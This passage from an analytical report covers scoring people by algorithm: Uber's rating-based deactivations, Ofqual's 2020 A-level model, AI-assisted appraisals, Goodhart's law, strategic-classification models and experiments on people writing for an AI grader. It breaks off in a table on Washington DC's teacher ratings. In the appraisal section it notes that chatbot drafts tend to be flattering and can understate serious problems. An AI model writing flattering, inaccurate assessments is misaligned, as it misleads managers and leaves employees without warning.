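Uber has tied drivers' accounts to customer ratings for more than a decade. Business Insider's *A lawsuit forced Uber to explain why it deactivates drivers* reports that drivers in San Francisco received a document in 2014 warning that an average below 4.6 out of 5 could lead to *deactivation*, the loss of their account. Uber's *Driver Deactivation Policy* (2020) explains that each city has its own minimum because people in different cities rate each other differently.

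Uber's presentation *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023) describes how low ratings can lead to the closure of a driver's account in Minneapolis–St Paul. The software averages a driver's last 500 ratings. As the average approaches 4.5, which was then the lowest minimum in the country, Uber warns the driver by email and text message. If the average falls below 4.5, Uber suspends the account until the driver completes a course on improving quality. The driver then has several trips to raise the average, and if it stays too low, Uber closes the account permanently.

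Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings, so a single bad one does little harm. A one-star rating in place of a five-star rating lowers the average by 0.008, so a driver who otherwise got only fives would need 63 ones to fall below 4.5. DoorDash averages only 100 ratings, so each one-star rating lowers a courier's average five times as much, and 21 of them would take it below 4.2 if the rest were fives. An Uber driver would also fall below 4.5 if 251 riders gave her four stars and the other 249 gave her five, even though many of those 251 may have thought four stars meant she had done well.

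In 2023 Uber stopped counting one- and two-star ratings from abusive riders, as well as any rating with a complaint about the price, traffic, a bad map or mechanical trouble with the vehicle. This removes some of the luck from a driver's score, but if a rider leaves two stars because of the fare and doesn't say why, the rating still counts.

By Uber's account, a driver's average rating triggers warnings, suspension and account closure. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), drivers then have 30 days to appeal, and Uber normally answers within 14 days. In *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), Uber promises that a real person evaluates every appeal. This process seems closest to one in which a score takes effect unless someone objects, although Uber says that human reviewers are involved in the vast majority of decisions about account access. A driver with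 a low rating may also lose access to only part of the platform.

Drivers dispute how useful those appeals are. Rideshare Drivers United, which represents more than 20,000 drivers in California, has sued Uber, alleging that it denies appeals automatically or answers them evasively. Uber calls the suit baseless, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New lawsuit alleges Uber is violating drivers' rights. Here's how* (2026). Dutch courts have also examined how much humans were involved in such decisions, in cases against Uber and its rival Ola.

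*Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) cites city data showing that ride-hailing companies in Chicago reinstated fewer than 4% of the more than 30,000 drivers they had removed. In Minnesota, a community organisation that helps drivers appeal had submitted 51 cases by September 2023, and Uber reactivated the driver in about 12% of them. Neither figure shows how many removals were mistakes. The Chicago total covers removals of every kind and probably includes many drivers who never appealed, and the Minnesota organisation may have chosen stronger cases than average.

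Most removals probably have nothing to do with star ratings. Uber lists expired documents and background checks as the most common reasons for losing access. *FareShare* (2025), a paper on helping drivers contest deactivations, adds safety complaints and suspected account fraud. Devins Baker had given about 18,000 rides and had a rating of 4.96 when he lost access through an automated message alleging reckless driving. He says he braked to avoid a car that was merging dangerously, and that a passenger without a seat belt fell off the seat.

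A driver can watch a published star rating fall and try to raise it, but *FareShare* finds that the companies have no clear thresholds for the violations that lead to deactivation. Uber argues that when a rider reports a sexual assault, it may have to act on imperfect information to protect others. That is a strong argument for suspending someone quickly after a serious complaint, but a much weaker one for removing someone because their average rating is 4.49.

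### England's A-level grades in 2020

Universities in England usually make offers that depend on A-levels, exams that students take at about 18. In March 2020 the government cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, instead asked teachers to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved, and to rank the students in each subject.

Teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had imagined how students would do on a good day, according to the executive summary of Ofqual's interim report. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using the grades unchanged would have penalised students whose teachers were strict. Ofqual considered the rankings more reliable, because research suggests that people are better at comparing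 students than at predicting their grades.

The full report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), describes the model that Ofqual used to standardise the grades. For each school and subject, it predicted the share of students at each grade or above:

predicted share = past share + *r* × (expected share this year − expected share in the past)

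The past share came from the school's results over the previous three years. Both expected shares came from the national relationship between A-level grades and GCSEs, the exams that students take at about 16. The factor *r*, between 0 and 1, was lower if many students' GCSE results were missing, so that the adjustment was smaller when there was less information.

In the report's example, 19.1% of a school's past students had earned an A or A*. From their GCSEs, the national pattern would have predicted 18.8%. This year's students had better GCSEs, with a predicted 22.5%, and *r* was 0.89:

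19.1 + 0.89 × (22.5 − 18.8) = 22.4%

The school had 35 students in the subject, so about 8 would get an A or A*. Those grades went to the students their teachers had ranked highest. The eighth student would get an A and the ninth a B, even if their teachers could barely tell them apart.

A school's record could also limit its best students. Suppose no one at this school had earned an A* in the previous three years. With the other A* figures from the example unchanged, the model would predict an A* for 1.2% of this year's students, or 0.4 of a student. An outstanding student could easily miss the grade because earlier students hadn't earned it. Ofqual (2020) had also decided not to account for trends, because of the risk of unfairness, so a steadily improving school got no credit for further progress.

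The model made an exception for schools with fewer than 15 students in a subject, giving more weight to their teachers' grades because no statistical model could predict so few results reliably. Small groups therefore benefited more from generous teacher grades. The share of A*s was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin and 0.2 points above it in mathematics. At private schools, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points from 2019, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Smaller classes probably explain part of that difference, though Ofqual pointed out that changes also vary by type of school in a normal year.

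The model lowered 39% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers submitted. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and raised about 2%. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. It also found no evidence that the process introduced bias against any demographic group. But a model that is unbiased on average can still give many individuals the wrong grade, and students often lose a university place by a single grade.

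A student whose offer required two As and a B could fall short if the model lowered one of her As to a B. The university could still admit her, and Ofqual urged universities to be flexible. The model largely determined the grade, but the university made a separate decision about the place, using the grade as its main evidence.

Results came out on 13 August, and students, parents and schools protested. Nobody had sat an exam, so Ofqual couldn't use a student's answers to explain why her grade was lower than the one her teacher had given. On 17 August the government replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades, according to the notice on *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that students kept the calculated grade if it was higher. By then universities had spent four days filling places, so some students who regained their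 grades still couldn't start their chosen course that autumn.

The reversal brought back the problem the model was meant to solve. At least 37.7% of grades were now A or above, compared with about 25% in 2019, and students with stricter teachers were again at a disadvantage. Yet many people evidently found it easier to accept a grade that was too high from a teacher who knew the student than one that was too low because of the school's past results.

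### AI-assisted appraisals in offices

In office appraisals, a language model can influence a decision without producing a score. In 2025 JPMorgan Chase, a bank with more than 300,000 employees, began letting staff use its in-house AI system to help write year-end reviews. In its guidance, the bank calls the output a "starting point" and makes employees responsible for what they submit, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*. Carrier Management reports that managers may not use the tool to assign performance scores or to decide pay or promotions.

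The rule prevents the most obvious abuse, asking a chatbot whom to promote, but the tool can still influence a promotion through the text of the review. Suppose a manager types in a few notes on two employees, and the tool describes one as "dependable" and the other as "ready for greater responsibility". If the manager leaves the wording alone, a promotion panel may treat it as her considered opinion. She would still have chosen the scores herself, so nobody would have broken the rule.

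Automated ratings could have real benefits. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Carrier Management that AI can often be more objective than a human manager, who may forget much of the year and give too much weight to recent events. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI at the corporate card company Ramp, would dislike having an AI grade all his work and his manager simply read out the result. But he would also feel bad if his manager spent hours reading 2% of his work and based the review on that.

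Cappelli also expects employees to take a review less seriously if they suspect their boss didn't write it. Chatbot output tends to be flattering, so a review drafted with a chatbot may understate serious problems. An employee could then get a pleasant review and no warning before losing her job.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that companies which buy these tools are probably trying to save managers' time. David Walton, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, recommends that managers write something first and use AI to improve it, rather than giving it a heap of notes and asking for a full review. Writing first makes the judgement more likely to be the manager's own, but it saves less time.

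Tussyadiah (2026), in *Should managers use AI to judge employees?*, argues that managers should remain responsible for decisions about promotion, redundancy and dismissal, because an algorithm can estimate who is likely to succeed but can't determine what is fair. This is an expert's opinion, not an experimental result, and most employers would probably agree. The harder problem is that a manager can formally have full responsibility for a decision and still have based it on a draft she barely changed.

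It is unclear how common such drafts are. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reports that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by Headway, a company that sells a self-improvement app, said they had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, compared with 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. If the sample was random, its margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But the survey doesn't distinguish a manager who used AI to correct her grammar from one who had it write the whole review. The earlier survey asked about drafting or revising a review, so the different wording may explain the apparent fall. Managers may also be reluctant to admit to something their employer forbids, and companies often commission such surveys for publicity. A more useful survey would ask managers who chose the rating and whether they had written anything before opening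 the tool.

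## Why a measure changes once people's careers depend on it

The calculations so far are mostly based on the assumption that agents handle calls the same way whether or not they can lose their jobs over a low score. Social scientists warned against that kind of assumption in the 1970s, and economists and computer scientists have since worked out in more detail how people might respond.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

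Donald Campbell was an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he claimed that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt that number, and the more likely the number is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". People now call this Campbell's law.

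Campbell's example of police departments judged by the share of crimes they solve illustrates both claims, the first about the measure and the second about the work. Officers could corrupt the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They could also improve it by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he may not have committed, which corrupts justice. In an example closer to a call centre, employment office staff who were judged by the number of cases they handled held quick interviews that did little good.

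Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal. He thought a school test could be a good indicator of achievement as long as teachers were teaching normally, but that it lost this value once the scores became the goal of teaching. Similarly, if a company tests an LLM grader on calls made before the scores affected anyone's job, the results may not hold for calls made afterwards.

He wanted researchers who evaluate programmes to refuse to evaluate individuals. His reasons were partly moral, but he also pointed out that people can sabotage an evaluation if their careers are at stake.

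Goodhart's law comes from central banking. In 1971 Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management, which the economist Goodhart (1984) describes in *Problems of Monetary Management* as troublesome in practice. Central banks had begun to set targets for measures of the money supply because these had moved predictably with other parts of the economy. Goodhart recalls, in an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), that the relationships broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

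Goodhart's law can hold even if nobody cheats, because it concerns the relationship between a measure and what it is meant to indicate. Suppose 40% of agents in the invented call centre end each call by summarising what will happen next. Within a week, 10% of their customers call back, compared with 20% of other agents' customers, so the overall rate is 16%. The company adds the summary to its criteria, and soon every agent gives one. If the summaries prevented repeat calls, the overall rate will fall to 10%. But if the agents who gave summaries had fewer repeat calls only because they were more careful, the rate will stay at 16%, and the summary will no longer help the company identify careful agents.

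Campbell and Goodhart each described a tendency for measures to deteriorate once they become targets, but neither said how quickly or how far. A score that has lost half its value might still be better than a supervisor's guess, although people often shorten both laws to the claim that any such measure is useless.

### When a score covers only part of the job

A score can make work worse even if it is perfectly accurate and nobody cheats. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows this with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is the American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking and more on the basic skills tested.

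In a simple version for a call-centre agent, she puts effort *e*₁ into work that the grader measures, such as following the script. She puts effort *e*₂ into work that it doesn't, such as checking with the warehouse that a refund has gone through. Her effort has a cost to her:

cost = (*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2 + *e*₁*e*₂/2

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last. The final term means that effort on one kind of work makes the other more tiring. She also cares about doing her job well, so each unit of effort on either kind of work is worth 1 to her. The score adds a reward *b* for each unit of measured effort, which could be a bonus or a lower risk of dismissal.

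She will increase each kind of effort until one more unit costs her as much as it brings:

*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 = 1 + *b*

*e*₂ + *e*₁/2 = 1

The solution is *e*₁ = 2/3 + 4*b*/3 and *e*₂ = 2/3 − 2*b*/3. The reward raises measured effort and lowers unmeasured effort:

| | No reward (*b* = 0) | Reward of 1 (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effort | 0.67 | 2 |
| Unmeasured effort | 0.67 | 0 |
| Total value if both kinds are worth 1 per unit | 1.33 | 2 |
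| Total value if unmeasured work is worth 3 per unit | 2.67 | 2 |

The agent's total effort rises by half, from 1.33 to 2, and her score triples. If the unmeasured work is worth three times as much per unit as the measured work, the company is still worse off. It loses one unit of unmeasured effort for every two units of measured effort it gains, so it breaks even only when unmeasured work is worth exactly twice as much per unit. A more accurate grader wouldn't help, because the grader in this example makes no mistakes.

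Even when both kinds of work are equally valuable, part of the company's gain comes at the agent's expense. The burden of her effort rises from 0.67 to 2, while the satisfaction she gets from her work rises only from 1.33 to 2. Leaving aside the reward, which is a transfer from the company, she loses as much as the company gains. The company and the agent would be better off in total with a reward of 0.5 than with no reward or a reward of 1.

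Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general formula for the best reward. Without measurement error, it is

best reward = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured work. *C*₁₂ is how much harder a unit of one makes the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly unmeasured work gets harder as the agent does more of it. In the example, *C*₁₂ is 1/2 and *C*₂₂ is 1. If both kinds of work are worth 1, the best reward is 0.5. If unmeasured work is worth 3 instead, the best reward is −0.5, so the company should ideally penalise agents for following the script. In practice it could only remove the reward, because agents can easily lower their own scores. If the score also depends on luck and the agent dislikes risk, the best reward is closer to zero.

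A larger reward can also be better under the formula. If one kind of work makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative, and rewarding the measured kind increases both. For example, an agent who takes careful notes because the grader looks for them may find the customer's problem easier to solve.

At the other extreme, effort on one task may be a perfect substitute for effort on the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder who divides his effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy and attention to detail, which she can't. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead him to put all his effort into speed. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract pays a fixed fee, even if he doesn't mind risk.

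This conclusion depends on people doing some good work without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their work up to a point. If the call-centre agent had no motive of her own, she would make no effort of either kind until the company rewarded her, and the score could only help. Managers who disagree about performance pay may therefore be disagreeing about how much their staff would do without it.

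Fast-food chains offer some evidence for the model. Franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, so she has a reason to protect it even with a strong incentive to increase sales. A salaried manager with the same sales incentive might neglect it. This evidence compares contracts, so it doesn't show how employees would respond to a score.

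### Getting over the cut-off

In the multitask model, the reward grows steadily with the score. A cut-off creates a different incentive, because a single point can decide whether someone keeps her job. Computer scientists study such incentives as part of *strategic classification*, the design of rules for sorting people who may change themselves in response.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. A school that used the number of books to select pupils would give parents a reason to fill the attic with books nobody reads. The model is a game in which the institution first publishes its rule, and each person then decides whether to change what the rule takes into account. She chooses new characteristics *x*′ in place of her original ones *x* to maximise

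*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

where *f* is the value of the result and *c* is the cost of the change. She changes only if she gains more than she pays. The institution tries to choose the rule that will still classify people correctly, according to their original characteristics, after everyone has responded.

Suppose each point gained by gaming takes an agent in the invented call centre 1 unit of effort, and she would put in up to 5 units to keep her job. Suppose also, for simplicity, that scores contain no luck and that without gaming everyone who deserves to stay would score at least 60. If the cut-off is 60, every agent between 55 and 60 will raise her score to 60 by gaming, and nobody below 55 will try. The number of flags falls from 67 to about 23, just as it would if every agent improved by 5 points, but service is no better. The company could tell gaming from improvement by looking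 at all the scores, because gaming would raise the average by only about 0.1 and leave a cluster of agents at exactly 60.

If the company recognises the problem, it can raise the cut-off to 65. The agents who honestly score below 60 can no longer afford to reach it, so the company flags the 67 people it meant to flag. But about 92 agents who honestly score between 60 and 65 now have to game as well, or lose jobs they deserve to keep. Other cut-offs give different results:

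| Cut-off | Agents honestly below 60 who pass | Agents honestly at 60 or above who must game to pass | Agents honestly at 60 or above who get flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 62 | 31 | 30 | 0 |
| 65 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 150 | 92 |

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* as the average minimum cost that a person who deserves to pass would have to incur to do so. With a cut-off of 60, the social burden is zero. With a cut-off of 65, the 92 agents incur an average cost of about 2.2 each, or 0.22 when averaged over all 933 deserving agents. The total cost of gaming across all agents is more than twice as high at 65 as at 60.

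Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general, as long as appearing more qualified takes more effort. An institution that becomes more accurate by defending itself against gaming always increases the social burden. Raising the cut-off past a certain point, 65 in the call centre, also reduces accuracy. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should usually choose a policy between ignoring gaming and doing everything possible to prevent it. In the call centre, a cut-off of 62 would be such a compromise. It would let 31 weak agents through, but far fewer good agents would have to game the score.

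The burden can also be heavier for some groups than others. Suppose the grader rewards a style of English that takes a native speaker 1 unit of effort per point to imitate, and a colleague who learned English as an adult 2 units. Both honestly score 62, the cut-off is 65, and keeping the job is worth 5 units of effort to each of them. The native speaker spends 3 units and reaches the cut-off. Her colleague would need 6, which is more than the job is worth, and so accepts being flagged. Milli and colleagues show that when raising a score is harder for one group in this way, a higher cut-off never narrows the gap between the groups' burdens and usually widens it.

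The gap can also widen if raising a score is equally hard for both groups but one group's qualified members start with lower scores. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the threshold for a loan therefore increased the extra burden on creditworthy black borrowers, however hard the researchers assumed each point was to gain. They used real scores but assumed how hard it was to raise them, and they did not observe how borrowers would respond to a higher threshold.

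### Gaming and real improvement

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the rule misclassifies any agent who raises her score from 57 to 60 and passes, because the institution wants to judge her by how she started. But if she improved by learning to verify customers' addresses, many managers would say the score had worked as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish useful effort from gaming and ask when a scoring rule can encourage only useful effort.

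In one example, a teacher grades a test and some homework. An hour of studying raises a student's score by 2 points on each. An hour of cheating on the test raises only the test score, by 3 points, and an hour of looking up homework answers online raises only the homework score, also by 3. If only one score counted, the student would gain more per hour by cheating or looking up answers than by studying. Studying is faster when both count, because matching an hour of it would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of looking up answers, for a total of 80 minutes.

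The student therefore has a reason to study, provided that the teacher balances the test against the rest of the grade. If each extra hour adds as much as the last, studying raises the grade most when the test counts for between one-third and two-thirds of it. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the final grade, while an hour of studying adds only 2.

A suitable balance exists only if

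(studying's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect on the test) + (studying's effect on the homework ÷ copying's effect on the homework) ≥ 1

Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. If cheating and copying each added 5 per hour, the sum would be 0.8. The student could then match an hour of studying with 48 minutes of cheating and copying, so no set of weights would make her spend all her time studying.

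Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that a complicated formula can't solve this problem. Whenever a rule that rewards better results can produce a particular mix of effort, a simple weighted sum of the measures can too. A company whose measures are all easy to game therefore needs different measures or a way to make gaming harder.

In the call centre, an agent can get credit for sympathy by repeating a few phrases. She can also lower her count of repeat calls by telling customers to wait ten days before ringing again, if the company counts only calls within a week. Solving the customer's problem should improve both measures, so rewarding both may make honest work the easiest way to do well, but that depends on how quick the tricks are compared with solving problems.

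The company could also prevent gaming by scoring agents on something they can't change, such as their school exam results. But as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, a rule that people can't influence gives them no reason to improve.

Some responses to a score are hard to classify as either gaming or improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests welcome working more effectively, teaching more and working harder, while cheating is clearly unwelcome. The other three, reallocation, alignment and coaching, are harder to judge. The agent in the multitask model reallocates her effort when she stops checking refunds and follows the script more closely. Her scripted work improves, so this isn't gaming in the usual sense, but her customers may still be worse off.

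### What the models leave out

These models generally assume that people know what the score rewards. In Hardt and colleagues' game, the person knows both the rule and the effort or expense of every change. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls knowledge of the rule a key assumption of the field, and instead studies people who have to infer the rule from examples. That seems closer to the situation in the British call centres where many union representatives suspected that tone or accent affected scores. If an agent disguises her accent when an automated system grades only transcripts, her effort doesn't change her score.

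Workers may also learn the rule gradually. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's recommendations. A score could work well when a company introduces it and get worse as agents share what they learn, so a successful three-month trial may be weak evidence of how well it will work in its second year. Keeping the rule secret may delay this, but people can often work out much of the rule from the decisions they see.

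*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models people who may not fully understand the rule and who aim to pass with a reasonably high probability. Luck makes the score uncertain even for an agent who knows the rule. In the invented call centre, luck in a single quarter has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, so one more point raises an agent's chance of clearing 60 by at most 7 percentage points. If her job is worth 5 to her, that increase is worth less than 0.4. She loses 1 by gaming for the point, so nobody would game once luck is included.

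But a job is probably worth far more than five points' effort. If it were worth 50 points' effort, agents would keep gaming until their expected scores reached about 69. Almost a quarter of the workforce would then have a reason to game, including people who normally score 65 and would seem safe if luck didn't affect scores. High stakes may therefore put pressure on many more people than the cut-off suggests.

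The models also assume that people choose whatever benefits them most. Kleinberg and Raghavan leave behavioural biases to future research, and Milli and colleagues say that real people are unlikely to respond optimally. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who enjoy their work, but in their model a reward doesn't change that enjoyment. An agent who feels insulted by constant scoring might stop caring about the refunds, while another might take pride in a good score and work harder at everything.

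Some agents will also refuse to game their scores on principle. In the simple example without luck, about 44 agents honestly scored between 55 and 60. If half of them refused to game, the company would flag those 22 and keep the other 22, whose work was no better.

Employers also need a lot of information. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that whoever designs the score knows how each kind of effort affects each measure, but a call centre would probably have to guess how much faster it is to learn a phrase than to solve a problem. To apply the multitask model, the call centre would also have to know whether unmeasured work is worth more than twice as much as measured work, but it has no scores for the unmeasured work.

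## How people change their work to suit the score

The models of multitasking and gaming predict the direction in which people will change their work when a score starts to matter, but not the size of the change. Researchers have measured the size in some cases. In online experiments, they told some people that an AI would judge them and others that a human would, then compared how the two groups behaved. In schools, they followed teachers whose jobs, or whose pupils' progress to the next grade, depended on a score.

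### Writing for ChatGPT or for a person

In November 2024, Almog and colleagues hired 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. Each person wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. The researchers picked 105 of them at random and told them that ChatGPT would mark the captions. They told the other 103 that a graduate student would, and neither group knew about the other.

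Both groups had the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate). Both earned $8 for taking part, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Only a fixed share of captions could win the bonus, so nobody gained from having a lenient marker. ChatGPT and three graduate students then marked every caption out of 9, regardless of which marker the writer had expected.

| | Writers who expected ChatGPT | Writers who expected a person |
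|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Captions containing pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average mark from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average mark from the graduate students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The student markers and ChatGPT disagreed about which group did better, and the length of the captions helps to explain why. An extra 100 characters added about 1 point to the students' marks but only half a point to ChatGPT's. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, which should have raised the students' marks by about 0.22 points, but the students gave them only 0.10 more, a shortfall of 0.12. The same calculation gives a shortfall of 0.38 in ChatGPT's marks. Almog and colleagues' estimates, which also allow for the picture and the writer's demographic group, put the quality of the captions written for ChatGPT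 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation lower at a given length.

This loss is easy to overstate, because the writers chose how long to make their captions and the students generally thought longer ones were better. By the students' marks, a customer who simply wanted 20 good captions would have done slightly better with the people writing for ChatGPT. The loss matters more if readers' time is valuable, since each character added less to a caption's quality.

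Almog and colleagues treated pasting as the main sign that someone had used outside help, such as a chatbot. The students gave pasted captions higher marks, which accounts for the slight lead of the group that expected ChatGPT to mark their work. When the researchers compared the groups separately for pasted and typed captions, the students' marks no longer differed reliably. The difference in time also disappeared, because a typed caption took nearly three times as long as a pasted one. But the people who expected ChatGPT still wrote more, whether they typed or pasted, and ChatGPT still gave them lower marks.

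Almog and colleagues suggest that the other group kept its captions short because it thought a human reader would prefer that. If so, the writers misjudged their reader, since the students rewarded length twice as strongly as ChatGPT did. Pride may also have played a part. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their happiness with a high mark at 4.41 when it came from a human and 4.09 when it came from ChatGPT. This difference in questionnaire answers is small and doesn't establish that pride improved anyone's captions.

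#### What 75 minutes of captions can't show

Participants took 75 minutes on average, whereas a call-centre agent has months to learn what the grader scores highly and to compare notes with colleagues. Her response to the grader could grow stronger over that time, or she could stop thinking about the grader at all. Participants could win a dollar for a good caption, but their jobs weren't at risk and they had no customers who might ring back to complain.

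The experiment compared two kinds of assessment and had no group whose writing went ungraded, so it can't show whether people work better or worse under an AI grader than when nobody grades them. The model was GPT-4o, and people's ideas about what a chatbot will rate highly have probably changed since 2024.

Evidence from real jobs is scarcer. In an earlier study, Almog, Martin and two co-authors found that professional tennis umpires changed how many mistakes they made, and what kind, once an AI began checking their calls. But no human had systematically checked those calls before, so the study can't separate the effect of being checked by an AI from the effect of being checked at all.

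Employers still have a strong financial reason to switch to automated marking. Marking all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming. The three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and together cost $6,480. At those prices, a company might accept a modest decline in quality, or might not notice it.

### Presenting oneself to an algorithm

People also change how they describe themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. People who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

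In one study, 1,138 people answered questions about how they approach tasks on two occasions, at least four days apart. On the first occasion, those who faced no assessment rated themselves an average of 5.42 out of 7 for analytical thinking. Those who expected a human assessor gave themselves 5.60, and those who expected an AI 5.85. So people presented themselves as more analytical when they expected either assessor, but the increase was more than twice as large for the AI.

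Shifts of this size can change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues considered a hypothetical employer that accepts anyone who scores above 6, and found that 27% of participants would be selected only if an AI assessed them. Other thresholds gave similar patterns. People's answers would probably vary between two occasions even with the same assessor, so some of the 27% probably crossed the threshold by chance.

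Describing oneself on a questionnaire has no real consequences, so the researchers also tried a task that did. They asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranking helped decide who could join a paid research pool. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if all four come first, and to 18 if the two types are evenly mixed. The median total was 18 for people who expected a person to assess them and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving two analytical attributes up one place each.

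The effect is fairly consistent, but small. The surveys show that people adjust their answers when an AI assesses them, and the participants who moved from an AI assessor to a human one adjusted them back. De Bellis concludes in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) that "we become what we believe AI wants to see" and lose our humanity in the process, but a few days of surveys can't establish that.

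#### The belief behind the change

Goergen and colleagues attribute the shift to people's belief that AI values analysis over intuition. In a study of 513 people who imagined applying to a college, participants rated how much an AI would prioritize analytical qualities at 5.79 out of 7, compared with 4.19 for a human assessor. The more strongly they held this belief, the more analytically they said they would approach the task.

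A correlation like that might have other causes, so the researchers tried to change the belief itself. They asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm could be wrong. These participants then ranked their attributes much as they would have for a human assessor. In another experiment, participants had to give a reason an algorithm might be able to judge emotion and intuition. They presented themselves as slightly *more* intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

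That last result complicates the researchers' advice to employers. Their article *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, recommends telling candidates exactly what the AI evaluates and making clear that it can value creativity and intuition. Candidates would then at least be responding to the same information. But the experiment suggests that many would shift their answers towards creativity and intuition, so employers would still not learn what they are really like.

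Applicants may adapt their behaviour to an AI assessor even when there isn't one. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had completed game-based tests from Equalture, a Dutch recruitment company. Equalture hadn't told them who or what assessed the tests, and its software doesn't use AI, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2025). Most suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, and those with stronger suspicions reported changing their behaviour more. The correlation was 0.12, so suspicion accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in how much people said they had adapted.

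#### Adding a human assessor

Some employers tell applicants that an AI will screen them but a human will make the final decision. Goergen and colleagues tested this arrangement with the same ranking task and about 2,300 people. The median sum of the analytical ranks was 18 under an AI alone, 19 under an AI followed by a human, and 20 under a human alone. The promise of a human decision only partly reduced the effect. This makes sense if applicants think they must get past the AI before a human sees them.

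All 12 studies concern selection, where applicants supply much of the evidence. The findings are more relevant to self-reviews and promotion applications, in which employees describe their own work, than to ratings of recorded work. A call-centre agent, for example, can't make a transcript more analytical by claiming to be analytical. Even when employees describe their own work, they may learn over several rounds what the assessor actually rewards, while most applicants get one attempt and often no explanation.

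In exploratory results, people who expected an AI to assess them also described themselves as less creative and less willing to take risks, and said they would put in less effort. The caption writers, however, wrote more for an AI. Saying how hard you will work is different from writing a longer caption, and neither experiment shows how much effort an employee would make over a year.

### When the threat of dismissal raises performance

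The strongest evidence that a high-stakes score can improve work comes from IMPACT, a rating system that the public schools of Washington, DC, introduced in the 2009–10 school year. Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, studied its first three years, when the rules were these:

| Score | Rating | Consequence for the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Below 175 | Ineffective | Immediate dismissal |
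| 175 to 249 | Minimally effective | No normal pay rise for experience, and dismissal the next year unless the rating improves |
| 250 to 349 | Effective | No special reward or penalty |
| 350 or above | Highly effective | A bonus of up to $25,000, and a large permanent pay rise after two such ratings in a row |

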